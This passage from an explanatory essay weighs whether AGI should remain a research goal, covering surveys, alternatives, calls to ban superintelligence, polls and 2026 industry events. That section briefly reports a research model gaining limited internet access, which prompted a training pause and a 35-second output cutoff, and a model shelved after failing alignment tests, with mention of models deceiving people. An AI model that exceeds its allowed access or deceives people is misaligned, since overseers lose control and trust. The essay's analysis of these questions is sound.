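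The other answers suggest that many respondents wanted AGI research to continue with more care. Most did not support halting it, or thought that nobody could enforce a halt, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. And 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so the choice may have seemed rather theoretical to them, though it seems less so now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. That is a stronger demand than the 2025 survey's, although both are mainly about speed.

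### Other goals and what each gives up

Researchers could go back to building specialised tools. AlphaFold is the best argument for this, because it met a need that biologists had already identified and they could check its predictions in a laboratory. A specialised tool is also easier to test. Engineers normally test a machine under the conditions in which people will use it, which is impossible for a system that is supposed to work anywhere.

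The main drawback of relying on narrow tools is that we lose uses that nobody planned, such as many of the proofs of 2026. Each tool also needs its own data and team, so problems that affect few people or poor people may never get one. Narrow tools are not always safe, either. AAAI mentions researchers who took a system meant to avoid toxic molecules and, by reversing one sign, made it design highly toxic ones.

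The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped make present AI systems possible, wants AI that is general but not autonomous. In February 2025 he and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would have no goals of its own and would try to understand the world without acting in it. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The group hoped that the system could speed up research and also check whether the plans of other AI systems were dangerous. Later that year Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

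This proposal could keep many of the promised benefits in science and medicine. It would give up the agents that companies now sell to write software, send email and make purchases without supervision, and much of the expected profit depends on these agents. A Scientist AI also might not remain harmless when other people use it. Someone could write a simple program that repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to achieve some aim and then carries out the answer. The combination would behave much like an agent, so Bengio's design would still need rules about who may use it and how.

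Other critics would build AI to help people at work instead of replacing them. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argue that the dominant vision of AI treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself, when much of it comes from people working together. Developers therefore measure success by how well a machine imitates a person rather than by how much more a group of people can do with it. Siddarth and colleagues also warn that this vision concentrates money and decisions in a small engineering elite.

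If developers followed this advice, customers would lose some of the savings from full automation, and urgent research would sometimes wait for a person to catch up. Whether a program helps workers or replaces them also depends on the buyer. If a program lets each nurse look after twice as many patients, a hospital could use it to shorten its waiting list or to halve its nursing staff, and the developer has little control over which. Siddarth and colleagues' goal would therefore need support from employers or the law as well as from engineers.

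In the journal *Science* in 2023, Jack Stilgoe, one of the three people behind the AREA framework, called for a "Weizenbaum test" that would judge AI by its usefulness to the public. It is named after Joseph Weizenbaum, the critic who asked what speech recognition was for. Alan Turing had suggested a different test in 1950, under which a machine might count as intelligent if people could not tell its conversation from a person's. Stilgoe's test could apply to AGI and to any of the alternatives. A system that proves famous theorems but helps few people might do worse on it than an ordinary program that books hospital appointments.

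Usefulness is hard to judge in advance, as Weizenbaum showed when he underestimated speech recognition. A test of usefulness would work better on systems people already use, where a researcher can compare the results with what the same money achieves elsewhere. It would also need a rule for whose needs count most, since an assistant that is useful to an advertiser may be a nuisance to everyone else.

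Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think AI companies and many of their critics pay too much attention to what AI can do. They expect AI to improve quickly and to transform society, but at a speed that depends mostly on people and organisations. In April 2025, two of them argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, a sense of the word that allows for enormous effects.

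Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some technologists expect a superintelligent machine to cure nearly all diseases soon. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, and usually end their argument there. Kapoor and colleagues would then ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe. They have started a research organisation, STABL, to work on such questions. They want society to prepare for AI's harms in many ways besides making the models safer. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars.

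They do not ask whether anyone should build AGI, and their position leaves its developers most of what they want. But their view bears on that question, because if slow trials and cautious hospitals are what limit the benefits, a more capable model adds less than the companies promise, and money spent on running trials might save more lives. The answer depends partly on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and have begun to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written.

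### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow AGI as a research aim at all. The most prominent call for a ban concerned a more extreme goal, superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon.

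Unlike most warnings about AI, the statement requires public support before superintelligence can be built. Even a safe superintelligence would be forbidden if people did not want it, so its supporters would have to explain what it was for. But a company could accept the prohibition and still pursue AGI as OpenAI defines it, because a machine can outperform people at most paid work without surpassing everyone at nearly everything. The statement also does not cover how a government would detect a breach.

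At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). His objection is weaker while the largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, but it will become stronger if the cost of training keeps falling.

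In a poll described in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. On "expert-level AI", which is closer to AGI, 17% opposed developing it at all, and another 40% wanted development halted until it was proved safe and controllable. Most of the people who objected to expert-level AI would therefore accept it once it was safe, and were not rejecting the goal itself. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns on this issue, so the poll's wording deserves more scrutiny than usual.

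Other pollsters have mostly asked about speed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The wording made a large difference. Quinnipiac University asked about powerful AI systems and offered the option of stopping "until their safety can be evaluated", which 30% chose. A week earlier, CBS News and YouGov asked about AI research and development in general, without that condition, and 12% wanted it to stop. In that poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop.

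None of the five questions was about whether companies should be trying to build AGI, though one of the surveys has a related result. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans think the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Both priorities are in tension with a plan to build highly autonomous systems that do most jobs better than people. But "protecting workers" could mean anything from retraining to a ban, so to find out what people think of the plan, a pollster would have to describe it and ask them.

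In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies also asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven had objected to the software's purpose, whereas these employees said that AI could help create a dramatically better future and wanted time to make it safe.

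### What changed in 2026

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

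OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment, or how reliably a system does what its developers intend. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

Anthropic has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks. Dario Amodei said the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models for general use until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

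Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast AI's capabilities grow.

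The table applies the four questions from the earlier cases to these events.

| Event | What changed | Main cause | What would have happened anyway | Later or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Pace, by about two weeks each time, and safeguards | Risk, including a model's access to the internet | Training would probably have continued | Training resumed with tighter controls |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | One product | Poor results in alignment tests | An October release | A successor came out in November |
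| Anthropic's delay | Pace, by at least six weeks | Risk, without a particular incident | An earlier start to training | Smaller-scale research continued, with training due in January |
| Bills in Congress | Nothing yet | Concern about dangerous models | Unclear | Still proposals in early December |

Every change that had taken effect concerned pace, safeguards or a single product. These changes have some value, since a model that deceives people less is an improvement, and OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Public pressure may also have contributed to the pauses, although the companies do not say so and cite security and alignment instead.

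The bills would give AI the sort of regulator that drugs and pesticides already have. Transformer describes powers to test models, block them and slow their development, but mentions no requirement for a company to explain why it wants to build a model, who would benefit or what else could meet the same need. A company could therefore satisfy such a regulator while aiming to replace most paid work.

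### Has anyone changed the goal?

No leading developer appears to have given up AGI in response to its critics. Some have renamed the goal, but Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is at least as ambitious as AGI. Microsoft came somewhat closer to giving it up in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, announced that it would work towards a "humanist superintelligence". He rejected a race to AGI and said he wanted systems with limits on their autonomy, often built for particular problems such as medical diagnosis. This stated goal differs from AGI, but Microsoft had just gained the right to pursue AGI on its own under a new agreement with OpenAI, so it was setting conditions on a new effort rather than abandoning an existing one.

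LawZero has a different goal, but it was founded with that goal and is far smaller than the companies it hopes to influence. It shows that people will fund an alternative, but not that an existing laboratory can be persuaded to adopt one.

The American government has moved the other way. President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, 2026), and Hendrix notes that his administration also rejected calls for a slowdown. If the government treats superintelligence as a prize, it is unlikely to ask companies why they want it.

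The earlier cases help to explain why the goal has survived. Researchers and organisations mostly changed direction when they had committed little, whereas the AI companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars. Google's managers gave way in 2018 because they could not easily replace their staff. Employees of today's AI companies may have similar power, but so far they have used it to ask for a slower pace. The companies will need these employees less if they automate AI research, which the employees warn in their statement could be close.

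Rivalry is the other obstacle. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers a company or country that must decide whether to let AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still, while a rival faces the same choice. Conitzer argues that we do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

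A company that tries to build AGI can add almost as much danger when a rival is also trying as when no rival is. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. If the rival waits, the company raises the risk from zero to 10%. If the rival goes ahead, the company raises it from 10% to 19%. To justify starting on grounds of safety, developers who say that AGI is coming anyway therefore need some version of the belief that their own attempt would prevent a rival's or make it safer.

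Delay helped end the SPICE balloon trial because the project had a fixed end date. AGI research has no such date, and developers expect AGI to be worth more each year, so they can pause many times and still build it. Limiting what the systems may do would affect the goal more than delaying the research. For instance, a government could license general models to advise people but forbid companies from building models that act for long periods without supervision.
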